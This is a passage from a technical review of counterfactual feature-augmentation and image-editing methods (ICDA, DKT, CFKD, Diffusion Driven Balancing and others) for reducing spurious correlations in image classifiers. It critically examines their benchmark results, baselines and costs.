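$$A_1 + A_0 = 1 + 0.5(p - r) \le 1.5$$

The lower of the two is at most 75%, and the same holds for the green images. Apart from random variation in the label flips, no classifier can exceed 75% on its worst group, however it uses colour.

Average accuracy also has a limit. In the test set, colour predicts the label 90% of the time once one knows that the correlation has reversed. Using shape as well can't improve on that, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. The best possible average is therefore 90%, and a classifier that achieved it by following colour would score zero on its worst group. DKT's figures, 91.45% on average and 78.36% on the worst group, exceed both limits.

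The comparison probably mixes different versions of the dataset. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), which introduced CNC, sorts the digits into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). On that version, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 94.5% accuracy on the worst group when they trained without any correlation. CNC's average of 90.88% would be unremarkable on the five-class version but is impossible on the two-class version. DKT's score must also come from a version with fewer wrong labels, although the DKT paper names the two-class version.

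On Colored MNIST, the methods that appear in both the ICDA and DKT comparisons average at most 74.1%. Of the six newer methods in DKT's comparison, counting DKT itself, five average more than 75%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), by another team, reports results consistent with the lower figures, with averages of 73.5% to 74.1% for GroupDRO, LISA and reweighting when the colour correlation is 80%. DKT's score on this dataset is therefore not evidence that it beats LISA or GroupDRO.

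ICDA's scores exceed the 75% limit only slightly. Its average accuracy is 76.1%, which is 1.1 points or about 3.6 standard errors above the limit for a test set of 20,000 images, and its worst-group accuracy is 75.3%. It is harder to explain how ICDA got near the limit. Colour is the better cue in the training set, so nothing would lead a method that used only the class labels to discard it.

The other methods that come close to 75% in Zhou and Wu's comparison all use colour labels. ICDA could have got the information those labels provide from the validation set, where colour is useless for predicting the class, if Zhou and Wu used that set to choose the settings. But choosing among five augmentation strengths probably wouldn't be enough to remove the influence of colour almost entirely, so their description doesn't explain the result.

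The ICDA and DKT papers test each benchmark at only one correlation strength, so a test at several would also be informative. In the 2025 comparison, raising the correlation from 80% to 99% lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 38.7% for GroupDRO and from 73.2% to 10.2% for LISA. ISDA's penalty on the cue shrinks as the correlation gets stronger, whereas another class's mean still contains the missing attribute. If the shifts work as intended, ICDA and DKT should therefore keep more of their accuracy than ISDA.

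### Three other explanations for the gains

Even where the scores are plausible, the other class's statistics may contribute little to the gains, because ICDA's loss also corrects for class frequency, which directly helps some of the worst groups.

In the CelebA training set, dark-haired men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1. Dark-haired people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1 overall, and the frequency term corrects for this overall imbalance. The correction lowers the odds against a man being blond from 48 to 1 to about 8 to 1, without using any information about gender. It also helps with waterbirds on land.

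On CivilComments, sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, as Koh and colleagues did, can produce 13.2 of the 17.5 points that ICDA gains over ordinary training. Class balancing explains DKT's results less well, because DKT has no frequency term. DKT's strategy network receives the class proportion as an input, but nothing in its objective specifically favours rare classes.

A second possibility is that the methods simply require larger margins on difficult examples. On two-class benchmarks, ICDA's other-class terms affect almost only misclassified examples. Most of a biased classifier's mistakes are in the rare groups, so raising the loss on mistakes gives those groups more influence on training, whatever the added term contains. One could test this by replacing the other class's mean in the loss with a plain margin of the same size for each example. If worst-group accuracy stayed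 the same, the gain would not depend on moving a waterbird's features towards a land background.

The third explanation is general regularisation, meaning that the loss improves classifiers even when the cues they learned in training still work at test time. Zhou and Wu's results on the standard versions of CIFAR support this, since these datasets have equal class sizes and test images much like the training images.

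| Test error | ISDA | RISDA | ICDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 5.98% | 6.47% | 4.89% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.58% | 3.79% | 3.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 26.35% | 28.42% | 25.21% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 17.98% | 18.46% | 17.03% |

A cue that holds in both the training and test images is useful, so ignoring it should usually raise the error. Retraining the last layer, for example, lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. ICDA lowered the error on CIFAR, which suggests that it does something besides removing spurious cues. Zhou and Wu instead interpret the result as evidence that ICDA breaks spurious correlations between the CIFAR classes.

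The 26.35% error for ISDA with ResNet-110 is also an odd baseline, because Wang and colleagues obtained it by combining ISDA with dropout. ISDA alone had an error of 27.57%. ICDA's advantage is therefore 1.1 points if Zhou and Wu also used dropout, and 2.4 points if they didn't.

A related method makes the general explanations more plausible. *Boosting Model Resilience via Implicit Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024) introduces Meta-IADA, which shifts features to make examples harder or easier to classify. When its features are turned back into pictures, they also show changes of angle, colour and background, so such pictures can't establish that a method produces counterfactuals. Removing parts of Meta-IADA to test their effects showed that its terms for generalisation and robustness both mattered, and that a third term, for fairness between classes, helped when class sizes were unequal.

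### What the ablations test

Accuracy fell each time Zhou and Wu removed one of three parts of ICDA: the other classes' means and covariances, the class-frequency term, or the extra margin for difficult examples. But they ran these tests on standard and unbalanced CIFAR, where nobody has identified an attribute whose link with a class changes between training and test.

The DKT paper compares its forms of shift on ImageNet-GLT, where some attributes become more or less common at test time. Neither paper removes the other-class term on a benchmark with group labels, so neither shows whether that term helps a classifier recognize waterbirds on land.

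The published worst-group comparisons include neither ISDA nor logit adjustment, the two special cases of ICDA. Running both on Waterbirds, along with ICDA without the other-class terms, would take few resources and would show how much each part of ICDA contributes.

CLP is the only one of these methods with an ablation on Waterbirds. Zhou and colleagues tested a variant with the same reference set but without the pictures whose object or background had been replaced. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.1%, and average accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.3%. The altered pictures therefore seem to help, though a 1.7-point difference in worst-group accuracy is small for three runs.

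That test concerns CLP's reference images, not shifts that use class statistics. The variant already reached 90.1%, close to GroupDRO's 90.6%, using group labels for 40 images and a penalty on sensitivity to the background. Zhou and colleagues tested that penalty separately only on unbalanced CIFAR, where removing it reduced accuracy.

### ImageNet-GLT and the disputed baseline

ImageNet-GLT lies between the benchmarks with a known spurious attribute and those with only unequal class sizes. In its three tests, the class frequencies, the attribute frequencies or both differ between training and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

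| Method | Classes change | Attributes change | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.52 | 41.73 | 34.75 |
| Logit adjustment | 46.53 | 41.73 | 37.80 |
| ISDA, in the DKT paper | 42.66 | 43.34 | 36.44 |
| ISDA, in the ICDA paper | 47.66 | 47.62 | 39.44 |
| ICDA | 52.11 | 50.52 | 42.73 |
| CLP | 52.01 | 51.12 | 43.03 |
| Meta-ICDA | 52.76 | 51.74 | 44.15 |
| Meta-IADA | 53.45 | 52.54 | 44.36 |
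| DKT | 54.87 | 54.32 | 45.64 |

The middle column is the most useful for separating the explanations. Logit adjustment scores exactly the same as ordinary training there, as expected when all the training classes are equally common. ICDA's frequency term therefore has no effect in this test, yet ICDA is 8.8 points more accurate than ordinary training.

How much of that gain comes from the other classes depends on which ISDA score is right. With the ICDA paper's score, variation within an example's own class accounts for 5.9 points, leaving 2.9 for the other-class terms and the extra margin. With the DKT paper's score, it accounts for only 1.6 points, leaving 7.2.

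Eight ISDA scores can be compared between the papers, counting accuracy and precision on ImageNet-GLT and on MSCOCO-GLT, a similar benchmark. Five of the eight differ by an exact whole number of points (5.00, 3.00, 7.00, 7.00 and 1.00). Retraining could explain differences of a few points, but independent runs would almost never produce so many whole-number differences. Neither paper explains them, and the CLP paper uses the higher ISDA scores.

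On MSCOCO-GLT, when both distributions change, ICDA scores 68.78%, only 1.2 points above the higher of the two ISDA scores. DKT scores 72.36% and Meta-IADA 70.06%. Across the four tests in the DKT paper, DKT leads Meta-IADA by 1.3 to 2.3 points, so Meta-IADA, which has a different rationale, also achieves most of DKT's gain over ordinary training.

ImageNet-GLT also has no named spurious attribute. Its attributes are clusters of images with similar features, and a cluster that is rare in one class may not be typical of another, so better accuracy on rare clusters is only indirect evidence that a classifier resists misleading cues.

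Both newer papers cite ICDA but leave it out of their comparisons. Based on the results reported in each paper, DKT outperforms ICDA by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, 1.6 on CelebA and 2.5 on CivilComments. CLP does worse than Meta-ICDA in all three ImageNet-GLT tests, even though CLP uses object masks and altered reference images. These comparisons are rough because the papers may have used different training settings.

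### Unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

The remaining experiments provide less evidence about spurious cues. In the unbalanced versions of CIFAR, the classes differ in size, but no known attribute changes its relation to the class at test time. With the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, accuracies on CIFAR-100 were 37.40% for ISDA, 43.89% for logit adjustment, 50.16% for RISDA and 50.18% for ICDA. Setting the strength for each example, which ICDA does and RISDA doesn't, gained only 0.02 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 at the same ratio.

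Meta-ICDA reached 50.96% on the same CIFAR-100 test, and CLP reached 48.34%. Both methods use a small balanced set for tuning, so part of their accuracy may come from those extra images rather than from the changes to the loss.

Zhou and Wu also tested wrong labels, which are a different problem. When they changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels to those of similar classes, ordinary training reached 70.77% accuracy, ISDA 86.14% and ICDA 88.76%. ISDA achieved most of the improvement without using other classes' statistics, while RISDA, which does use them, reached only 81.12%. ICDA also used its special rule for examples that fit their labels very badly, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the shifts either. With 1,000 correctly labelled images as a reference set, Meta-ICDA reached 90.21%, about the same as CLP's 90.36%.

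The DKT paper also tests classifiers on data from new sources, using Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals), FMoW (satellite images), and RxRx1 (images of cells from different experimental batches). It reports worst-group accuracy for FMoW and average accuracy for the other two.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.32% | 32.29% | 29.91% |
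| LISA | 77.15% | 35.52% | 31.90% |
| PDE | 75.72% | 35.91% | 31.92% |
| DKT | 78.94% | 37.35% | 32.43% |

These tests are relevant to spurious cues when a classifier has learned something specific to one hospital or batch, such as the colour of a stain. But images from a new source differ in many ways at once, and a classifier with generally better features would also do better on them. The gains are 8.6, 5.1 and 2.5 points over ordinary training, and 1.8, 1.4 and 0.5 points over the best competing method.

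The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for the improvement, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to have the same sign. With only three pairs, one per dataset, that test can't give a p-value below 0.125. The calculation must have used more pairs, perhaps individual runs, but the paper doesn't say what they were. Several runs on the same dataset would be weaker evidence than results from the same number of separate datasets.

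### Cost and independent tests

If the gains are real, ICDA achieves them with little extra computation. Across seven networks on CIFAR, training took 5.1% to 7.2% longer than ordinary training. Like ISDA, ICDA adds no time when classifying new images.

Memory use could be higher with more classes and longer feature vectors. For a network with 2,048 features, a full covariance matrix for each class takes about 17 megabytes at 32-bit precision. That is negligible for the two classes of Waterbirds, but 1,000 classes would need about 17 gigabytes. Storing only the diagonals, as Wang and colleagues did for ISDA on ImageNet, takes far less memory but discards information about which features vary together.

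Meta-ICDA and CLP need a trial update and a second gradient calculation at every step, which takes more computation than changing the loss. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 195 seconds with CLP and 198 with MetaSAug, which also uses trial updates. Zhou and colleagues give no time for ordinary training for comparison, and the CLP figure excludes preparing the reference images. The DKT paper gives no timings. DKT's strategy network is small and needs no trial update, so it should add little computation to that of the loss itself.

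All the results reported here for ICDA, Meta-ICDA, DKT and CLP come from papers with the same first author, Xiaoling Zhou. No other team seems to have published a test of these methods. Given the conflicting baselines and the impossible scores on Colored MNIST, an independent test would be more useful than another benchmark from the same group. Waterbirds would be the natural place to start, with every method trained from the same code and the settings chosen without group labels.

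## How does it compare with generating counterfactual images?

ICDA and DKT alter feature vectors, which people can't interpret by eye. Counterfactual image generation instead edits one attribute of a photograph, and the classifier then trains on the edited picture. This takes much more computation, but a person can check whether an edited picture of a dog still shows a dog.

### Filling in and recombining pictures

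Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, started from photographs in which people had marked the object. From a picture of a cat, they made two kinds of images. In one, they removed the cat, filled the gap and used the label "not cat". In the other, they kept the cat, altered the background and kept the label "cat". CLP's reference images follow the same pattern.

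The test images were photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, with each object moved onto a background from another class. Ordinary training reached 47.5% accuracy. Filling the gaps with a generative network raised it to 50.0%, while a cruder method, filling them with tiles copied from the background, lowered it to 45.9%. Shuffling the background pixels raised accuracy to 53.3%. Combining shuffling with generative filling and a penalty on sensitivity to the background gave 55.5%. Shuffling also raised accuracy on unaltered test photographs, from 82.0% to 83.5%, so some of its benefit is unrelated to misleading backgrounds.

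*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) generates images from scratch. Separate parts of the generator produce the shape, texture and background, and each can come from a different class.

### Replacing the bird and keeping the background

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, have since made such edits far more realistic. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, in *DDB*, presented in 2025, use one to create the rare combinations in a dataset. Their method, Diffusion Driven Balancing, works as follows:

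1. For each class, the method fits an artificial word to 20 to 40 pictures, so that the prompt "a photo of a [word] bird" produces a typical landbird or waterbird.
2. An ordinary classifier picks out the pictures in each class with the lowest loss, most of which have the usual background.
3. A segmentation model finds the bird, and the diffusion model replaces only that region with a bird of the other class.
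4. Two tests discard bad pictures.
5. The classifier trains again on the original and new pictures together.

A landbird in a forest thus becomes a waterbird in the same forest, and its label changes too. ICDA instead keeps the label and tries to change the surroundings.

The first test discards a picture if the ordinary classifier still gives the old class at least that class's average probability in the training set. The second adds up how much the pixels $k$ in the replaced region $M$ contributed to the score $f$ of the new class:

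$$\rho = \sum_{k \in M} (x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ is the edited one. The method discards pictures with a low $\rho$. If nothing outside the region has changed, $\rho$ is the rise in the new class's score. With two classes, the tests then measure much the same thing, and they differ mainly when the generator has also altered the background.

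Both tests rely on the biased classifier that the method is meant to correct. If that classifier classified birds only by their background, it would label even a perfectly drawn waterbird in a forest as a landbird, and the tests would reject the picture. The pictures that pass are therefore those for which the classifier already uses the bird to some extent.

On Waterbirds, the method altered 1,300 landbird images and discarded 531 of the results. That left 769 new waterbird images, nearly all with land backgrounds. The original training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy with that of other methods. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog images in which the training cats tend to appear with beds and sofas and the dogs with benches and bikes. DaC combines objects and backgrounds from different photographs without a generator.

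| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DaC | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing, nothing discarded | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

The lead on Waterbirds is too small to matter. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues fitted the artificial word to 10, 20, 30 and 40 pictures, worst-group accuracy there was 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3%, respectively. Their reported spread of 0.1 points measures variation across repeated retraining but not repeated generation. The 2.9-point lead on MetaShift is better evidence.

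CelebA is harder because the segmentation model has to find hair, and many of the non-blond people are bald or wear hats. Selecting images by low loss also worked poorly on this dataset. Of the 12,000 images selected from the non-blond class, 5,125 showed women, which the method should not have selected.

The method needs no group labels for training pictures, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose its settings using worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. They could also take the 20 to 40 pictures from that data.

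### Asking a teacher what the edit changed

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), in which the classifier's own mistakes guide the edits. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him.) CFKD searches for a small, realistic edit to an image that changes the prediction of a trained classifier, called the student. A teacher then compares the two images and decides whether the core attribute has changed.

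Suppose the student classifies a picture as "dog", and replacing the grass with water changes its answer to "drake". The teacher still labels the edited picture "dog", so it goes into the training set with that label. If the edit had turned the dog into a duck, the student would have been right to change its answer, and the picture would teach it nothing about backgrounds. This is what ICDA aims to do with feature vectors, plus a check that the picture still shows a dog.

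Feedback accuracy, the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, is also used to choose the best version of the student. It replaces accuracy on a validation set, which may contain the same spurious correlation as the training set.

For four of the five datasets, the tests used 1,000 pictures, with the spurious attribute matching the class in 98% of them. The fifth, a medical dataset called Follicles, has 1,507 pictures, with a match in 82% of them. The table gives average group accuracy, which counts every group equally. In Squares, the class is the brightness of a small square and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background. In Smiling, the spurious attribute is the opacity of a watermark. Camelyon17 has tissue from two hospitals with different stains. Follicles has pictures of rat ovaries, in which the class depends on layers of cells but is usually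 correlated with size.

| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random edits by a diffusion model | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD's gains are large, but they depend on the teacher, which in most experiments was a second network trained for the same task on data without the spurious correlation. Such a network has already learned what the student is supposed to learn. The competing methods had no such network. They did receive perfect group labels, which Bender and colleagues argue put CFKD at a disadvantage, but a teacher trained on unbiased data may help more than labels for 1,000 pictures. CFKD also improved students when the training data had no spurious correlation, which is consistent with the teacher passing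 on general knowledge of the task.

On Squares, with a weaker correlation, they also tried a human teacher and a teacher that checked whether the edit fell inside a mask of the core region. Both worked, but less well than the network teacher. With a teacher that answered at random, the student did no better than chance, so the extra pictures alone don't explain the gain.

The editing tool matters just as much. Three other tools for finding such edits left accuracy on Camelyon17 at 55.3% or lower, and two of them made no difference on Squares. Some changed only small details, and others failed to find an edit that changed the student model's prediction.

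### Learning from labels that look wrong

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, 2025) also search for small edits that change a classifier's prediction, but they use the new prediction as the training label. If an edit makes the classifier mistake a waterbird for a landbird, the edited image is labelled "landbird". A person would still see a waterbird with the wrong label, because the change is so faint that the printed examples magnify it 40 times. The training set excludes the original images. One would expect a classifier trained on such data to learn nothing useful, or to get the classes backwards.

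On ordinary Waterbirds pictures with their correct labels, the classifier's average accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 87.6% for one trained the ordinary way. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training.

Ilyas and colleagues provided part of the explanation in 2019. They found that a network trained on images with tiny adversarial changes and wrong labels can still learn to classify normal images. The changes contain patterns that the classifier they were designed to fool associates with the wrong label. People can't see these patterns, but they predict the label across the whole training set, so the new network learns them. It can then classify normal images because the same patterns occur there.

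That doesn't explain why the bias should shrink, since the patterns come from a classifier that relies on backgrounds. The difference may lie in how Sadiku and colleagues choose the edit. For a picture $x$ and target class $\tilde y$, they look for the picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x',\tilde y) - \tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y) + \beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_0$$

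The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the classifier predict $\tilde y$. The third favors pictures that resemble real members of the target class, using an estimate $\hat q$ of how common such pictures are. The last counts the altered entries. Networks trained on edits made without the last two terms had worst-group accuracies of 56.6% to 63.0%, below ordinary training. So resemblance to the target class or the small number of altered entries seems to help, but their effects can't be separated because the experiment changed both at once.

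The labels may also help. If every label is wrong, most pictures of water are labelled "landbird", which works against the usual shortcut. Sadiku and colleagues define the target as a wrong class, but they also write that they chose it uniformly at random. With two classes, these descriptions conflict unless "at random" just means the other class. If half the labels stayed the same, the background would not predict the class at all. In either case, the original background would stop supporting its usual class, but this can't be the full explanation, since the less successful edits used the same kind of labels.

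The worst-group accuracy of 76% is far below the figures reported for GroupDRO, last-layer retraining and ICDA on the same benchmark, so the result is more interesting for what it shows about labels than as a remedy. Moving an example towards another class can reduce bias whether the example keeps its old label, as in ICDA, or takes the new one, as here. Which label works depends on what the move contains and what else is in the training set.

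### Editing through a foundation model

CFKD's main practical problem is that it is slow, because its editing tool has to work backwards through a diffusion model many times for each picture. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) avoids this by editing the picture's features and then drawing the result with a diffusion model. The features come from a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) whose weights stay fixed, such as CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions. A dictionary lists directions in this feature space, ideally one per attribute. A second code, computed from the original picture, preserves the details that the features leave out.

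To explain a classifier, they first approximate it by a linear score $w^\top z$ on the foundation model's features $z$, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. They then move along one direction $v_k$ until the score has the same size but the opposite sign:

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

The dog on grass from the earlier examples has the feature vector (2, −1), and the dog weights minus the drake weights are (2, −2), so its score is 6. An edit that changes only the scene must move the second entry from −1 to 5 to bring the score to −6, while the body-shape entry stays at 2. A teacher who sees the edited picture can say that it still shows a dog and that the scene direction is spurious. ICDA's shift, however, always moves both entries.

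The diffusion model may also draw large edits badly. In the example, the average drake has a scene value of 2, so a value of 5 means more water than almost any real picture contains. The smaller $w^\top v_k$ is, the larger the edit has to be. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), an extended account from October, therefore limits edits to the range found in the data.

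The dictionary can come from labelled attributes or, without labels, from the directions in which the features vary most. Bender and Morik tested both on Squares. The table compares their method with SCE, the editing tool in CFKD, for a small network trained from scratch. "Gap closed" is how much of the distance to 100% average group accuracy the correction covers.

| Dataset and tool | Gap closed | Pictures per second |
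|---|---|---|
| Squares, SCE | 88.8% | 0.02 |
| Squares, labelled directions | 82.6% | 64 |
| Squares, unlabelled directions | 75.7% | 64 |
| Blond hair, SCE | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| Blond hair, CLIP directions | 20.4% | 12 |

The new method is hundreds to thousands of times faster but a few points less accurate. Its edits are also less reliable. On the blond-hair task, 42% of them changed the answers of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, compared with 92% for SCE. Checking the copy guards against counting meaningless changes that affect only one network. The Squares results somewhat overstate how well the new method works, because the foundation model there was trained to predict the brightness of the square and the background, which made the right directions easy to find.

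Bender and Morik compared editing pictures with editing features directly. For a linear classifier on top of the foundation model, they either removed the spurious direction from the features or trained on pictures edited along such directions. Removing the direction raised average group accuracy from 73.4% to 87.6% on Squares and from 55.0% to 66.8% on blond hair. Training on edited pictures raised it further, to 92.4% and 72.3%. They suggest that a foundation model stores the same information along several directions, so removing one leaves the others, while editing the picture and recomputing its features changes them all. If so, the same limit may apply to any method that shifts features directly.

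In the extended version, the teacher also judges each direction once instead of judging every picture. In one demonstration, a classifier uses features from a recent foundation model to separate freight cars from passenger cars. The method searched a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for those whose edits changed the classifier's answer. It found graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported as a spurious feature of freight cars, and a new spurious feature, a view straight down a railway track. Training on edits of the tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

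### Eight pictures of the rare kind

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compares CFKD with four other remedies under harsh conditions. It uses the same five datasets, and all but Follicles come in two versions of 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, 2% of each class's pictures have the attribute that is unusual for that class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and only the other has a rare group. Each rare group has 8 pictures for training and 2 for validation. Every comparison starts from the same small network, trained from scratch.

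P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, two methods new to this comparison, use group labels to find the direction of the spurious attribute in the network's features. In the simplest case, this direction is the mean feature vector of one class's pictures with the attribute minus the mean of those without it. In the running example, it is dogs in water minus dogs on grass, the vector that ICDA would need but can't compute. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

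The table gives average group accuracy in percent, with worst-group accuracy in brackets, when the methods that need group labels get correct ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | New last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
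| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
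| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |

CFKD has the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine rows, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why, because judging whether an edited tissue sample looks right requires a pathologist.

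This is weaker confirmation than the word "reproducibility" suggests. Both authors also worked on the CFKD paper, and the five CFKD scores that appear in both papers are identical to the decimal, as are all five Group DRO scores. They are probably from the same runs, with the same kind of teacher trained on unbiased data. The scores for last-layer retraining differ by up to 9.4 points, on Follicles, which shows how much the details of a baseline can affect its score.

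Last-layer retraining did poorly here, after doing so well on Waterbirds. The smallest group had 8 pictures, so the balanced set had only 32. They came from the original training set, and in most cases the network had already memorised all of them, so the loss was near zero and retraining changed little. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 pictures and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, average group accuracy rose by ten points. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended retraining on pictures the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender didn't set any aside, so that every method would have the same data.

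Group DRO improved average group accuracy in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Sagawa and colleagues designed it for training from scratch, but here it too had to start from a network with near-zero training loss, and it often needed hundreds of passes through the data.

Each rare group had only two validation pictures, which made choosing settings unreliable for every method that used them. A classifier that gets half of a rare group right has a one in four chance of getting both pictures right, and a single mistake on these pictures lowers average group accuracy on the validation set by 12.5 points. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond-hair data, validation accuracy was highest with the correction in the first layer of the network, while test accuracy was highest with it in the sixth. The problem was worst for methods with many settings, because a long search is likely to find a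 combination that scores well on the validation set by luck.

Delzer and Bender also tried to do without correct group labels. They used a tool that clusters heat maps of the classifier's decisions, hoping each cluster would correspond to one group. The tool produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets, and even then a person usually had to draw the clusters by hand. In one rare group, only 20% of the labels were right. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles.

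The failures show that the datasets contained more than one spurious attribute. On the blond-hair pictures, the tool often sorted people by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images, all from one class. Delzer and Bender had labels for only one spurious attribute per dataset, so they couldn't measure accuracy on the others.

Methods that depend on groups should have particular difficulty with several attributes at once. If two attributes are each unusual in 2% of pictures, independently of each other, a training set of 800 pictures would contain on average 0.3 pictures in which both are unusual, so a balanced set would usually be impossible. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD avoids this problem because it makes several different edits of each picture. That is plausible, but their datasets also had only one intended spurious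 attribute each, so nobody has tested it.

### What each approach needs

| Method | Needs beyond class labels | Main cost | Can a person check the altered examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICDA, DKT | nothing for training | slightly longer training | only through reconstructed pictures |
| Filling in objects or backgrounds | a box or mask for each picture | filling in each picture | yes |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | image generator, segmentation model, group labels for validation | one new picture per chosen example | yes |
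| CFKD | diffusion model for the data, teacher | about 50 seconds per picture | yes, and the teacher has to |
| Plausible counterfactuals | estimate of how common a picture is in its class | a search for each picture | hardly, the changes are too faint |
| Disentangled diffusion autoencoders | foundation model, matching diffusion model, teacher | fast edits once the models exist | yes, one direction at a time |

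The methods differ greatly in computing time. Delzer and Bender made four edits of each of 1,000 pictures. At the speed Bender and Morik measured for SCE, this would take about 55 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with one to six minutes for Bender and Morik's own method. Editing each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training pictures once would take about two years with SCE, or 30 hours at the speed of Bender and Morik's method on faces. ICDA avoids this image-generation time because it doesn't make pictures.

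Counterfactual images let people check for mistakes. Yazdan Parast and colleagues could see that their segmentation model had trouble with hats, and a railway engineer can tell that tracks alone don't make something a freight car. ICDA produces no images, so nobody notices when it adds part of a duck's body to a dog. Still, inspecting images works only if someone knows what a correct one looks like, as the tissue samples show.

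The DKT paper includes two methods that generate counterfactual images, but nobody seems to have directly compared counterfactual feature augmentation (ICDA or DKT) with Diffusion Driven Balancing, CFKD or disentangled diffusion autoencoders. In published results, Diffusion Driven Balancing scores within half a point of DKT on Waterbirds and below both ICDA and DKT on CelebA, although the papers define and tune their experiments separately. Neither of the two papers that test CFKD most fully reports a Waterbirds score for it.

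The 1,000-picture datasets would suit such a test. Seven of the nine uncorrected networks had fitted their training sets perfectly. On two-class data, ICDA's other-class terms almost vanish for examples that the network already gets right, so applying ICDA to these finished networks should have little effect. DKT would still shift every example towards the other class, so comparing the two would show whether those shifts help when only eight pictures contradict the shortcut.
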